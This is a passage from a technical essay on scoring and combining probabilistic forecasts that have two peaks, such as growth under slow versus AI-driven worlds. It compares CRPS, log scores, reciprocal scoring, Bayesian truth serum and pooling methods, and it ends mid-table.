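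Using a single curve that hides the gap between the peaks raises expected CRPS by 0.31, or about 9%, and expected log loss by 0.75 nats. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) explains that a difference in average log scores translates into a ratio of the densities that two forecasts place on the outcome. Here, the 0.75-nat difference means that the single curve typically places a little less than half as much density on what happens as the two-peaked forecast does.

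In the rows for single outcomes, the single curve gets a better CRPS than the two-peaked forecast at 15% growth, the centre of the fast peak, even though it puts less density there. It also does better at every other growth rate above about 4.7%. The honest two-peaked forecast has the better CRPS on average only because it scores better in the slow world, which the forecaster considers more likely.

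The two scores also rank the two mistakes differently. If the forecaster keeps both peaks but swaps their weights, giving the fast world 60%, the expected loss is 0.41 under CRPS and 0.08 under the logarithmic score. CRPS penalises this swap more than erasing the valley, while the logarithmic score penalises erasing the valley about nine times as much as swapping the weights. CRPS works well for an organiser who mainly wants good probabilities for the two worlds, but one who wants to know whether people are reporting the valley should use the logarithmic score.

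A forecast that leaves out the fast world altogether scores badly on both measures. Expected CRPS rises to 5.11, and expected log loss rises to about 34 because the left-hand curve gives growth of 15% almost no density.

### Whether near misses deserve credit

A score is local if it depends only on the probability or density at the outcome, and sensitive to distance if it also rewards probability placed nearby. The logarithmic score is local, and Waghmare and Ziegel prove that no other smooth proper score depends on the density at the outcome alone. CRPS and the ranked probability score are sensitive to distance. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the difference with two forecasts of a wind farm's output in five ordered ranges. Both gave 60% to the range that occurred, but one put the remaining 40% in the adjacent ranges and the other in the most distant ones. The quadratic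 score, a relative of the Brier score, is the same for both forecasts, while the ranked probability score is better for the first.

Bracher and colleagues use a forecast of hospital beds to argue that scores should credit near misses. Forecast A centres on 60 beds and forecast B on 80, with a narrower spread. The true number is 190, far above both. The logarithmic score slightly favours A, because its wider spread gives 190 a little more probability. The weighted interval score favours B, which scores 87.8 against A's 103.9 (lower is better). A hospital that had prepared for the worst 5% of cases would have had 128 beds under B and 118 under A, so B would have been more useful. They also argue that the log score is less robust, because one outcome that a forecaster considered nearly impossible can dominate the average. Capping the penalty, as FluSight did, makes the score improper.

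Du makes the opposite case with two-peaked forecasts. Two forecasts have the same shape but different centres, so one has an empty gap around 0 where the other has a peak. If the outcome is 0, CRPS favours the forecast with the gap, because 0 is its median. That forecast therefore gets its best score at an outcome to which it assigned no probability. Similarly, the invented forecaster gets a better CRPS if growth is 7.5%, in the valley, than if it is 15%. Du also objects that CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when the organiser changes the scale, for instance from years to the logarithm of years. Differences between log scores stay the same, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

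Researchers have had the same argument about football forecasts. Constantinou and Fenton recommended the ranked probability score because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. In one of their examples, the home side wins, and they prefer a forecast of 57% home win, 33% draw and 10% away win to one of 60%, 20% and 20%. In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) replies that a single result can't establish which forecast was better, because that depends on the match's unknown true probabilities. In two simulation experiments, it took fewer matches to identify perfect forecasts with the logarithmic score than with the ranked probability score or the Brier score.

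Krüger and colleagues conclude that the choice "appears ultimately subjective". For a two-peaked question, it can at least be based on the decision the forecast will serve. Someone deciding how many power stations to build loses roughly in proportion to the error, so a forecast that comes close has some value. But a forecast centred between the two worlds is of little use to someone choosing between policies that each suit only one of them. If the survey collects full distributions, the organiser can report both scores, naming the main one before anyone submits a forecast. If it collects only quantiles, the organiser can't calculate the logarithmic score without inventing the density between the quantiles and in the tails.

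### Why one outcome is not enough

If growth turns out to be 15%, a member of the fast camp, who held only the right-hand curve, will have given that outcome 2.5 times as much density as the invented forecaster did. If growth turns out to be 2.5%, a member of the slow camp will have given it 1.7 times as much. Near either peak, one camp scores better than the forecaster who was torn between them, but that doesn't show the camp had better reasons. A two-peaked forecaster can expect to score better than either camp only over many questions, because each camp is sometimes badly wrong.

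The number of questions needed to detect a difference between two forecasts depends on which forecasts are compared and which score is used. In the invented example, the honest report beats the single curve on about 85% of questions under the logarithmic score, but on only about 59% under CRPS. An organiser would need about 11 questions like these with the logarithmic score, and nearly 40 with CRPS, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

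These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Forecasts of growth, employment and energy use in 2040 may all depend on whether AI takes over most work, in which case thirty of them could provide little more information about the weights than one. To learn about the weights, the organiser needs questions that depend on different events and resolve on different dates. Questions about 2050 will resolve too late to provide that evidence, so they need methods that don't require a known outcome.

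### Calibration checks for two peaks

Calibration can be checked separately from the other qualities that a score combines. The standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. If growth turns out to be 15%, the invented forecaster's PIT is 0.8, because the forecast put 80% of the probability at or below that value. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

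In *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, Schulz and Lerch (2022) give the usual reading of a histogram of these values, in which a U shape means that the forecasts are too narrow and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A hidden valley produces a different pattern. If outcomes follow the two-peaked distribution but the forecaster always reports the single normal curve, five equal bins hold about 20, 40, 1, 9 and 30% of the outcomes instead of 20% each, and the nearly empty middle bin corresponds to the valley.

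The variance of a forecast's PIT values can be misleading here. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call a forecast underdispersed (roughly, too narrow) if this variance exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. The single curve's PIT values have a variance of about 0.10, so it counts as underdispersed even though its standard deviation is exactly right. Widening the curve would not give it the missing valley between the two peaks.

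Coverage checks, which measure how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals, have a similar weakness. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026), which proposes an evaluation method for problems where several answers fit the data, recommends them alongside CRPS. With the single curve, the 80% interval would contain 84% of outcomes, which looks fine, but the 50% interval would contain only 21%. The organiser therefore has to check narrow intervals as well as wide ones.

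Three simple counts go further with two-peaked forecasts:

- The first is the number of PIT values between 0.4 and 0.6. A calibrated forecaster has less than a 5% chance of having none there after 14 independent questions, whereas someone who hides valleys like this one would have none about 87% of the time.
- The second is the number of outcomes that landed in a valley. If each valley had a stated probability of 1.3%, as the range from 5% to 9% growth does here, two such outcomes in 20 questions would happen less than 3% of the time. The forecaster's valleys would probably be too deep.
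- The third is the share of outcomes that landed in the upper peak, which tests the weights. Telling a forecaster whose 40% peaks come true 40% of the time from one whose 40% peaks come true 20% of the time takes about 40 questions.

The organiser should choose the ranges before seeing the outcomes, since anyone can find an empty stretch in a small histogram afterwards. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about a particular question. If 40% of questions end in the upper peak, giving that peak a 40% chance every time is enough. Proper scores reward forecasters who can tell which questions will end in which peak.

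### What the platforms use

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score for all types of question. When it revised its scoring system, it considered switching to distance-sensitive scores for numerical questions and surveyed its users. Many found it counterintuitive that the existing scores gave no credit for coming close, but many also found distance-sensitive scores unintuitive for two-peaked forecasts. Opinion was fairly evenly split, so Metaculus kept its local scores. It had already chosen logarithmic scores over Brier scores because logarithmic scores respond more to probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

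Two details of the Metaculus system matter for a second peak. The first is a floor: the site adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every density, on a scale where a forecast spread evenly over the question's range has height 1. If the range is 40 percentage points wide, a person who leaves out the fast world gets a log loss of about 8.3 when growth is 15%, instead of 79. That loss is still far above the honest forecaster's 2.93, but it can't ruin a record by itself.

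Metaculus scores an outcome outside the question's range as the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether growth exceeded the upper limit. If the organiser had set that limit at 10%, the invented forecaster's second peak would become a single 38% probability of growth above 10%, and the forecast would earn the same score whether growth turned out to be 11% or 25%.

The site then reports two versions of the score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners were lucky forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions. Now, if someone has answered fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus averages their scores as if they had answered 40 and scored zero on the missing ones. Tournament prizes are proportional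 to the square of a person's total Peer score, with nothing for a negative total. Metaculus describes this as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. In a short tournament, squaring makes one large win worth more than several small ones, which gives someone whose forecast has two peaks a reason to bet on just one of them.

Organisations outside AI have chosen other scores. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected quantiles from many research teams, used the weighted interval score. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, used CRPS alongside the logarithmic score. Its entries were sets of simulated outcomes, so to calculate the logarithmic score the organisers had to sort them into bins. They also added one extra count for each possible outcome to avoid infinite penalties. They acknowledged that binning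 makes the logarithmic score improper. This problem doesn't arise when organisers collect densities directly.

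## Scoring questions whose outcome may never be known

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if someone can compute the score whatever the outcome. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and a forecaster who believes the probability is q reports p. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. But the first term applies only if humans go extinct, when nobody would be left to compute the score. Forecasters can therefore be scored only on the second term, which is lowest at p = 0, whatever q is. If humanity survives, an honest forecast of 30% scores 0.09, which is worse than the score of 0 for a forecast of zero.

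Changing the scoring formula doesn't help. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. This deters forecasters from reporting zero for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. But after extinction no forecasters would be left to receive the penalty, so zero is still the best report.

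Disasters short of extinction distort the incentive less. If a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability q, and the tournament would still pay out afterward with probability s, the best report under the Brier score is qs / (qs + 1 − q). With a belief of 30% and an even chance of payment, the best report is about 18%.

The same problem affects which forecasters appear to be good. In a hypothetical panel, 60% of the members put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and the other 40% put it at 30%. Survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence in the sceptics' favour, because they gave it a probability of 0.999 and the worried members gave it 0.7, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. Yet the worried members' Brier penalty would be 90,000 times as large as the sceptics'.

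A prize due in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to work, though it doesn't reward dishonesty. At an interest rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth about $11 today, and most of today's experts will not be alive to collect it. They also get no feedback to learn from. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. The pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

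### Paying people to predict each other

An organiser can score a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks as the squared error of that prediction grows. The organiser can pay out within days, even on a question about 2100.

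The argument that this produces honest forecasts starts with an example in which three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if all three answers match. Matching on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know somebody will, and everyone believes serious modelling leads to the same answer, then the only remaining equilibrium is 500 million.

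A panel split into two camps violates the last of these assumptions. In the invented panel, both camps have worked hard, but one has reached 0.1% and the other 30%. If the teams are large and the split is well known, the other team's median will almost certainly be 0.1%, so a member who wants the prize should report 0.1% whatever they believe. The peak at 30% then disappears from the answers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

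The median is less predictable in small teams. If the other team has 11 members drawn at random from this population, worried people have a 25% chance of forming its majority. Under a squared penalty, the best prediction is the average of the possible medians, about 7.5%, which lies between the camps. With 101 members, the chance falls to 2% and the best prediction to 0.7%.

People who also care about being right will compromise. In a second model, Karger and colleagues give each forecaster an intrinsic concern for the truth, with weight α, and a prize for matching the others, with weight π. The best report is

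f = (α × T + π × M) / (α + π),

where T is the forecaster's own estimate and M is the forecast they expect from the others. If everyone receives an unbiased signal about the truth and has no other information, T and M are equal, and honesty is the best strategy. A worried member of the invented panel has a T of 30% and an M of 0.1%. With equal weights, this person should report about 15%, a probability that neither camp believes.

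Reciprocal scoring preserves two peaks that everyone shares. If every member of the other team holds the invented growth forecast, with 60% on the slow world and 40% on the fast one, the team's median at each quantile reproduces both peaks. But if 60% of the team hold only the slow curve and 40% only the fast one, the median at every quantile comes from the slow curve, so the combined forecast omits the fast world.

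### The defenders' reply and the tests

Defenders reply that a forecaster's own careful conclusion is normally the best guide they have to what other careful people will conclude. Karger and colleagues choose forecasters with good records so that nobody has reason to expect a biased answer from the other side. They use large teams to deal with private information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for facts but less well for arguments, because the other team may know an argument and reject it.

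The first test was a randomised experiment in June 2021. Participants recruited online gave five quantiles for each of ten quantities that would be known on 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. The organisers offered one group prizes for accuracy, which they described as Brier scoring, and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. They offered the control group only a lottery. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

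| Group | People | Error of median forecast | Error across five quantiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For the median forecasts, the difference between reciprocal and Brier scoring was negligible (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. Across all five quantiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03).

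This is good evidence that predicting experts can motivate as much care as predicting events. However, the superforecasters who served as the target were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so they had a reason to match real outcomes that a panel on extinction would lack. The experiment also could not detect a hidden peak, because its second measure, the sum of the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five quantiles, rewards people for hiding their uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the quantiles are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the outcome is 75, which gives an error of 1,125. Entering 80 five times would give an error of only 125.

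For the second test, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policy options. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. This agreement did not guarantee accuracy, because the median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000 and the 95% quantile was 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by 29 September 2021.

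Karger and colleagues count the agreement as a strength because it shows that the method can avoid "bimodal forecast distributions with ambiguous interpretations". But an organiser who wants to know whether experts are divided can't rely on the agreement, because two teams would agree if everyone held the same view, and also if a minority had learned to predict the majority.

An anonymous survey after the tournament provides more direct evidence. Of the 19 respondents, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%. That is much smaller than the gap between 0.1% and 30%, but these forecasters had little to gain from misreporting because the teams mostly agreed.

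The 2022 tournament also used reciprocal scoring on its long-run questions, but the groups did not converge on them. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. When people misjudge the other camp in this way, paying them to predict its forecasts brings their answers together less than the theory implies. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also call it critical that forecasters cannot know one another's starting views. Publishing the results makes this harder to ensure, because participants in the next tournament can look up the medians.

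Two changes to the design would protect a second peak. The organiser can ask for each person's own forecast as well as the paid prediction, and publish those forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one in this way. The organiser can also pay for a separate prediction of each camp's median. Scoblic and colleagues proposed something similar in 2021 for four schools of thought on China. In the invented panel, the winning answers would be 0.1% and 30% for members of either camp. The prize would then reward knowing what each camp thinks, but the results would not show which camp is right.

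### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, pays people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each option. The payment for the answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

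The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think. Suppose the invented panel chooses between "below 1%" and "10% or more". The sceptics all predict that 20% of the panel will choose the higher answer, and the worried members all predict 50%. If the sceptics' prediction is right, a sceptic scores 0.09 for answering honestly and -0.18 for switching to the higher answer. If the worried members' prediction is right, a worried member scores 0.46 for answering honestly and -0.24 for switching to the lower answer. Both camps therefore expect to score best by answering honestly.

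When the organiser counts the answers, 40% of the panel have chosen the higher one, while the panel's average prediction was 29%. The worried members receive 0.33 each and the sceptics lose 0.10 each. Because a minority can win, the second peak remains, unlike under reciprocal scoring with large teams. But the worried members won because the sceptics underestimated how many of them there were, which has no bearing on whether extinction is likely.

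Publicity is a problem here too. If everyone knows from a previous survey that the split is 60 to 40, the predicted and actual shares are equal and both answers earn zero, so an honest answer scores no better than a dishonest one. The theory also assumes that people start from common beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned, which is doubtful for camps that disagree about how the world works.

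Karger and colleagues cite large online experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which Prelec's method made survey answers more honest. This is evidence about honesty rather than forecasting accuracy, and an honest answer about 2100 can still be badly wrong.

### A later panel as the judge

When an outcome will be visible but hard to define, such as the arrival of AGI, an organiser can let people in the future decide whether it has happened. One question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* A panel is less likely than one person to make an eccentric judgement, but it must still exist when the time comes to judge, and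 the forecasts can't be scored until it decides.

The forecaster must also allow for mistaken verdicts. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly declare it 10% of the time if it had not. The chance of a positive verdict is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, so an honest forecast of the verdict is six percentage points higher than the forecaster's probability for the event.

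LEAP's first survey went further and asked what percentage of its panellists would pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would pick rapid progress and 28% would pick slow. Murphy and colleagues and the institute's public announcement presented these predicted vote shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question on 14 November 2025 in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Three days later Connacher Murphy, a LEAP author, agreed in a personal reply that the results needed the words "best matching". Murphy still defended calling them probabilities, citing reciprocal scoring as a precedent for letting other people's judgements settle a question. But Murphy accepted that the report had not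 made this reasoning clear.

On 20 November Bouchard set out the objection to the probabilities in full, using an election as an analogy. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited another critic, who writes as titotal, with helping to persuade the institute. Titotal published a full analysis on 6 December.

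The two quantities differ because a vote share depends on how people will vote in each possible world. If r is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share who would choose "rapid" if it happened and b is the share who would choose it otherwise, the expected share is

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Three people with very different beliefs can all arrive at about 23%.

| Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" otherwise | Expected share |
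|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60% | 20% | 23% |
| 21% | 90% | 5% | 23% |
| 33% | 70% | 0% | 23% |

When a forecaster's belief about the panel's share has two peaks, the best single answer also depends on the scoring rule. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 40% chance, and expect 95% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The expected share is 41%, which is the best answer under the squared-error score that LEAP uses, even though the forecaster thinks a share near 41% is very unlikely. Under an absolute-error score, the best answer would be 5%.

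The correction fixed the description but not the data, because nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it. In the institute's later growth survey, respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice, and the group averages for rapid progress were all below 17%. The samples differed from LEAP's, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. But a drop is expected, because a few votes for "rapid" raise its share without making it the most common choice.

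An organiser who wants both the respondent's real belief and a forecast that can be scored can ask for the respondent's own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that the panel will choose it. Also asking what vote share the respondent expects in each scenario would show how much they trust the panel.

### Near-term questions

The last substitute is to score people on events that will happen soon and that bear on the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing these events by asking forecasters for the probability of the long-term outcome X if an early event A happens, and again if it doesn't. They compare candidate events by an evidence ratio:

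|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation within the two branches),

where ε is a small constant. In one of their illustrations, A is a score above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The probability of X is 45% with the high score and 10% without it. If forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of 15 points in each branch, the ratio would be about 2.3. For a baseball result that leaves the probability of X at 15% either way, the ratio is zero. Disagreement that remains within a branch lowers the ratio, so it favours events that would bring divided camps closer together.

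Scoring experts only on near-term questions gives them no reason to hide a second peak in their long-term forecasts, but also no direct reason to think hard about those forecasts, because payment doesn't depend on them. This scoring is useful only if skill on near-term questions carries over to long-term ones, or if the near-term events are evidence for one account of the future over another.

The 2022 tournament is the main test of whether skill carries over. When the Forecasting Research Institute analysed the results, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently on either the worried or the sceptical side.

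The choice of questions may partly explain why accuracy was not more closely related to beliefs about long-term risk. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or trends that continued, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. A worried person and a sceptic can both correctly expect an uneventful two years while disagreeing completely about 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and researchers can then test whether accuracy over five to eight years is more closely related to those beliefs.

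## Combining whole distributions without losing a peak

An organiser who has collected a hundred forecasts usually wants a single curve to show readers. The common methods of combining them give similar results when the forecasts are alike, but very different results when the panel is split. To compare the methods, suppose the invented growth forecast comes from a divided panel whose members are weighted equally. Sixty forecasters hold only the slow curve, with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1 point. The other forty hold only the fast curve, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 3 points.

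The methods below differ only in how they handle disagreement. If all hundred people had the same two-peaked curve, every method would return that curve unchanged.

### Five methods applied to one divided panel

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Peaks at | Chance of 5.7–9.3% growth | Chance of growth above 9.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 and 15 | 1% | 39% |
| Quantile averaging | 7.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 68% | 16% |
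| Pointwise median | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3% | About one in a million |
| Angular averaging at 80° | 7.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 and 13.8 | 7% | 35% |

The linear pool averages probabilities. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, its CDF is

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x).

The organiser picks a growth rate, averages everyone's cumulative probability at that rate, and repeats this for the other rates. At 5% growth, the slow camp's cumulative probability is 99.4% and the fast camp's is close to zero, so the pooled probability is about 60%. Averaging the densities gives the same distribution, which is the invented forecast with both its peaks.

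Quantile averaging works in the other direction. The organiser picks a probability p, reads off each person's value at that quantile and averages the values:

Q(p) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(p).

At the 25% quantile, the slow camp's value is 1.8% and the fast camp's is 13.0%, so the combined value is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 13.0 = 6.3%. When every forecast is a normal curve, the combined forecast is too, and Schulz and Lerch give its mean and standard deviation as the averages of the individual ones. Here the standard deviation is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The combined forecast puts 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of its mean, a range where the hundred forecasters, on average, put about 1%. The method is also called Vincentization, after a biologist named Vincent who used it in 1912, according to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

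Quantile averaging can also create peaks. Suppose everyone thinks both worlds are possible, but half the panel gives the fast world 30% and the other half 50%. Between the 50% and 70% quantiles, the first half's values are still in the slow peak while the second half's are in the fast one. Averaging them puts about 20% of the probability into a third peak near 8% growth, which nobody expects. The method also fails if someone's CDF is flat over a range, as when they give a bin 0%, because the quantile at that height has no single value.

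The pointwise median takes the middle CDF value at each growth rate, which here always comes from the larger camp. If members of the slow camp disagreed, the median would follow the tenth or eleventh of them, counting from the one who expects the fastest growth, and would still leave out the fast camp. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, prove that the median of the probabilities and the median of the quantiles give the same result for an odd number of forecasts. The two medians can differ when the number is even. With 50 people in each camp, the usual rule is to average the two middle values. Averaging the two middle probabilities gives the linear pool, which has two peaks, while averaging the two middle quantiles gives a single normal curve centred on 8.75%.

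The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that its area is 1:

f(x) = Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ / ∫ Π fᵢ(t)^wᵢ dt.

For normal curves, this amounts to weighting each mean by wᵢ divided by the variance. The slow camp's weight is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6 and the fast camp's is 0.4 / 9 = 0.044, so 40% of the people get 7% of the influence on the mean. If the widths were the other way round, with the slow camp uncertain and the fast camp precise, the single peak would be at 13.2%. The more confident camp dominates whether or not it has good reason for its confidence. One person who gives zero density to fast growth can even veto it for the whole panel. Before rescaling, the product here has an area of only 0.03, and an organiser who checks this number will see that the forecasts barely overlap. (With distributions that have much heavier tails than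 the normal, the logarithmic pool can keep two peaks.)

Taylor and Meng's angular averaging lies between the linear pool and quantile averaging. On a chart of the CDFs, the organiser draws parallel lines that slope down to the right at a chosen angle to the horizontal. Each line crosses each CDF once, and the average of its crossing points is one point on the combined CDF. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives the linear pool.

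The angle is meaningful only once the organiser has set the length of the horizontal axis. Taylor and Meng scale the axis to length 1 and suggest that it reach at least the 1% and 99% quantiles of every forecast, which for the invented panel means an axis from about 0% to 22% growth. At 80°, both peaks remain but have moved closer together. Near 60° the second peak is barely visible, and at 45° there is only one peak, near 7%. Doubling the axis from 22 to 44 percentage points reduces the panel's combined forecast at 70° from two peaks to one. Taylor and Meng's own example combines two equally wide curves with means three standard deviations apart, and the second peak appears only above about 85°. They recommend choosing the angle from past forecasts and outcomes, which an organiser asking about growth in 2050 doesn't have.

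### The case for a narrower combination

Of the five methods, only the linear pool always keeps the panel's peaks where the camps put them. But there is a serious argument that it overstates uncertainty.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide if the forecasts differ. The proof uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome and has a variance of 1/12 for a calibrated forecaster. The pool's CDF is the average of the individual CDFs, so its PIT is the average of the individual PITs. When the forecasts differ, their PITs are not perfectly correlated, so the average has a variance below 1/12. This means outcomes fall too often in the middle of the pooled forecast and too rarely in its tails.

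Simple algebra shows how large the excess is. Let y be the outcome, mᵢ each person's mean, m̄ the average of those means and D the between-forecaster disagreement, which is the variance of the individual means. Then

average of (y − mᵢ)² = (y − m̄)² + D.

If people's stated variances are right on average, and that average is v, then the left-hand side has an average of v over many questions, so the squared error of the panel's mean has an average of v − D. But the linear pool has a variance of v + D, which is too large by 2D.

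A simulation by Gneiting and Ranjan shows the effect. Three forecasters predict a quantity that depends on one piece of public information, three pieces of private information and chance. Each forecaster knows the public information and one private piece, and each is calibrated. Their forecasts have standard deviations of 1.73 to 1.79, but the linear pool's is 1.94, although it draws on more information than any of them has. Its PIT variance is 0.066, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast. The pool is too wide, but it still has a better logarithmic score than the best individual forecaster (a loss of 1.92 compared with 1.99).

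Lichtendahl and colleagues proposed quantile averaging as the remedy in 2013. They proved that it gives the same mean as the linear pool with a smaller variance, and it did better than the linear pool on forecasts from surveys of professional macroeconomists. Busetti later reached the same conclusion for quarterly growth and inflation, using weights based on past scores. Fakoor and colleagues report that simple forms of quantile averaging have won several forecasting competitions, though they suggest this may partly reflect how hard the competition problems were. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began with quantile averaging, switched to the median in mid-July 2020, and used a weighted quantile average after mid-November 2021.

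A similar argument supports the median. Hora and colleagues found that the median of calibrated forecasts is too wide, but less so than the linear pool, and a few extreme forecasts can't move it far.

### When disagreement is noise and when it is information

The case for narrowing assumes that the forecasters' differences are mostly errors that cancel out. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, opens with the classic example. At a competition in 1906, Francis Galton observed that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight came remarkably close to the true weight. The spread of the guesses was no reason to think that the ox might weigh as little as the lowest guess.

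Schulz and Lerch tested quantile averaging in a setting that fits this assumption almost perfectly. They combined weather forecasts from neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start and run their training. The forecasts therefore disagreed only because of noise, and quantile averaging did better than the linear pool.

The two camps in the invented panel have different models of the economy. One camp expects AI to take over most work, and the other doesn't. If one of them is right, growth will be near either 15% or 2.5%, and averaging their central forecasts gives a number that both camps rule out. In that case, the gap between the camps reflects real uncertainty about growth, and a combined forecast that removes the gap understates that uncertainty.

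The argument for narrowing fails when disagreement regularly exceeds the average stated variance. The forecasters then can't all be calibrated, so the theorem about calibrated forecasts doesn't apply to them. The invented panel, for example, has an average variance v of 4.2 and a disagreement D of 37.5. If panels like this one stated the right variances on average, the squared error of their mean forecast would average 4.2 − 37.5 = −33.3. A squared error can't be negative, so at least one camp's curve must be too narrow.

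Gneiting and Ranjan also point out that linear pooling often succeeds in practice because individual forecasts tend to be too narrow. Two camps are an extreme case of this. Suppose that, over many questions like this one, the slow world comes about 60% of the time. The PIT variance is then 0.110 for a member of the slow camp and 0.093 for a member of the fast camp. Both are above 1/12, which means both forecasts are too narrow. The linear pool's PIT variance is exactly 1/12, but that result depends on the camps' sizes matching the true frequencies, which a headcount doesn't guarantee.

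Taylor and Meng describe work by Cooke and several co-authors in which the linear pool was also noticeably more accurate than quantile averaging on expert forecasts from many applications. Cooke warns that quantile averaging understates uncertainty. For electricity prices, two studies favoured the linear pool and a third favoured quantile averaging, while for wave heights the two methods were about equally accurate. Expert panels on AI look more like Cooke's cases than like a set of neural networks trained on the same data, but none of these studies separately tested panels split into two camps.

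Lichtendahl and colleagues proved that the linear pool's CRPS is never worse than the average of its members' scores, and Taylor and Meng proved the same for quantile and angular averaging. The table, in which lower scores are better, shows that these guarantees help little in choosing a method.

| Growth | Average member's CRPS | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
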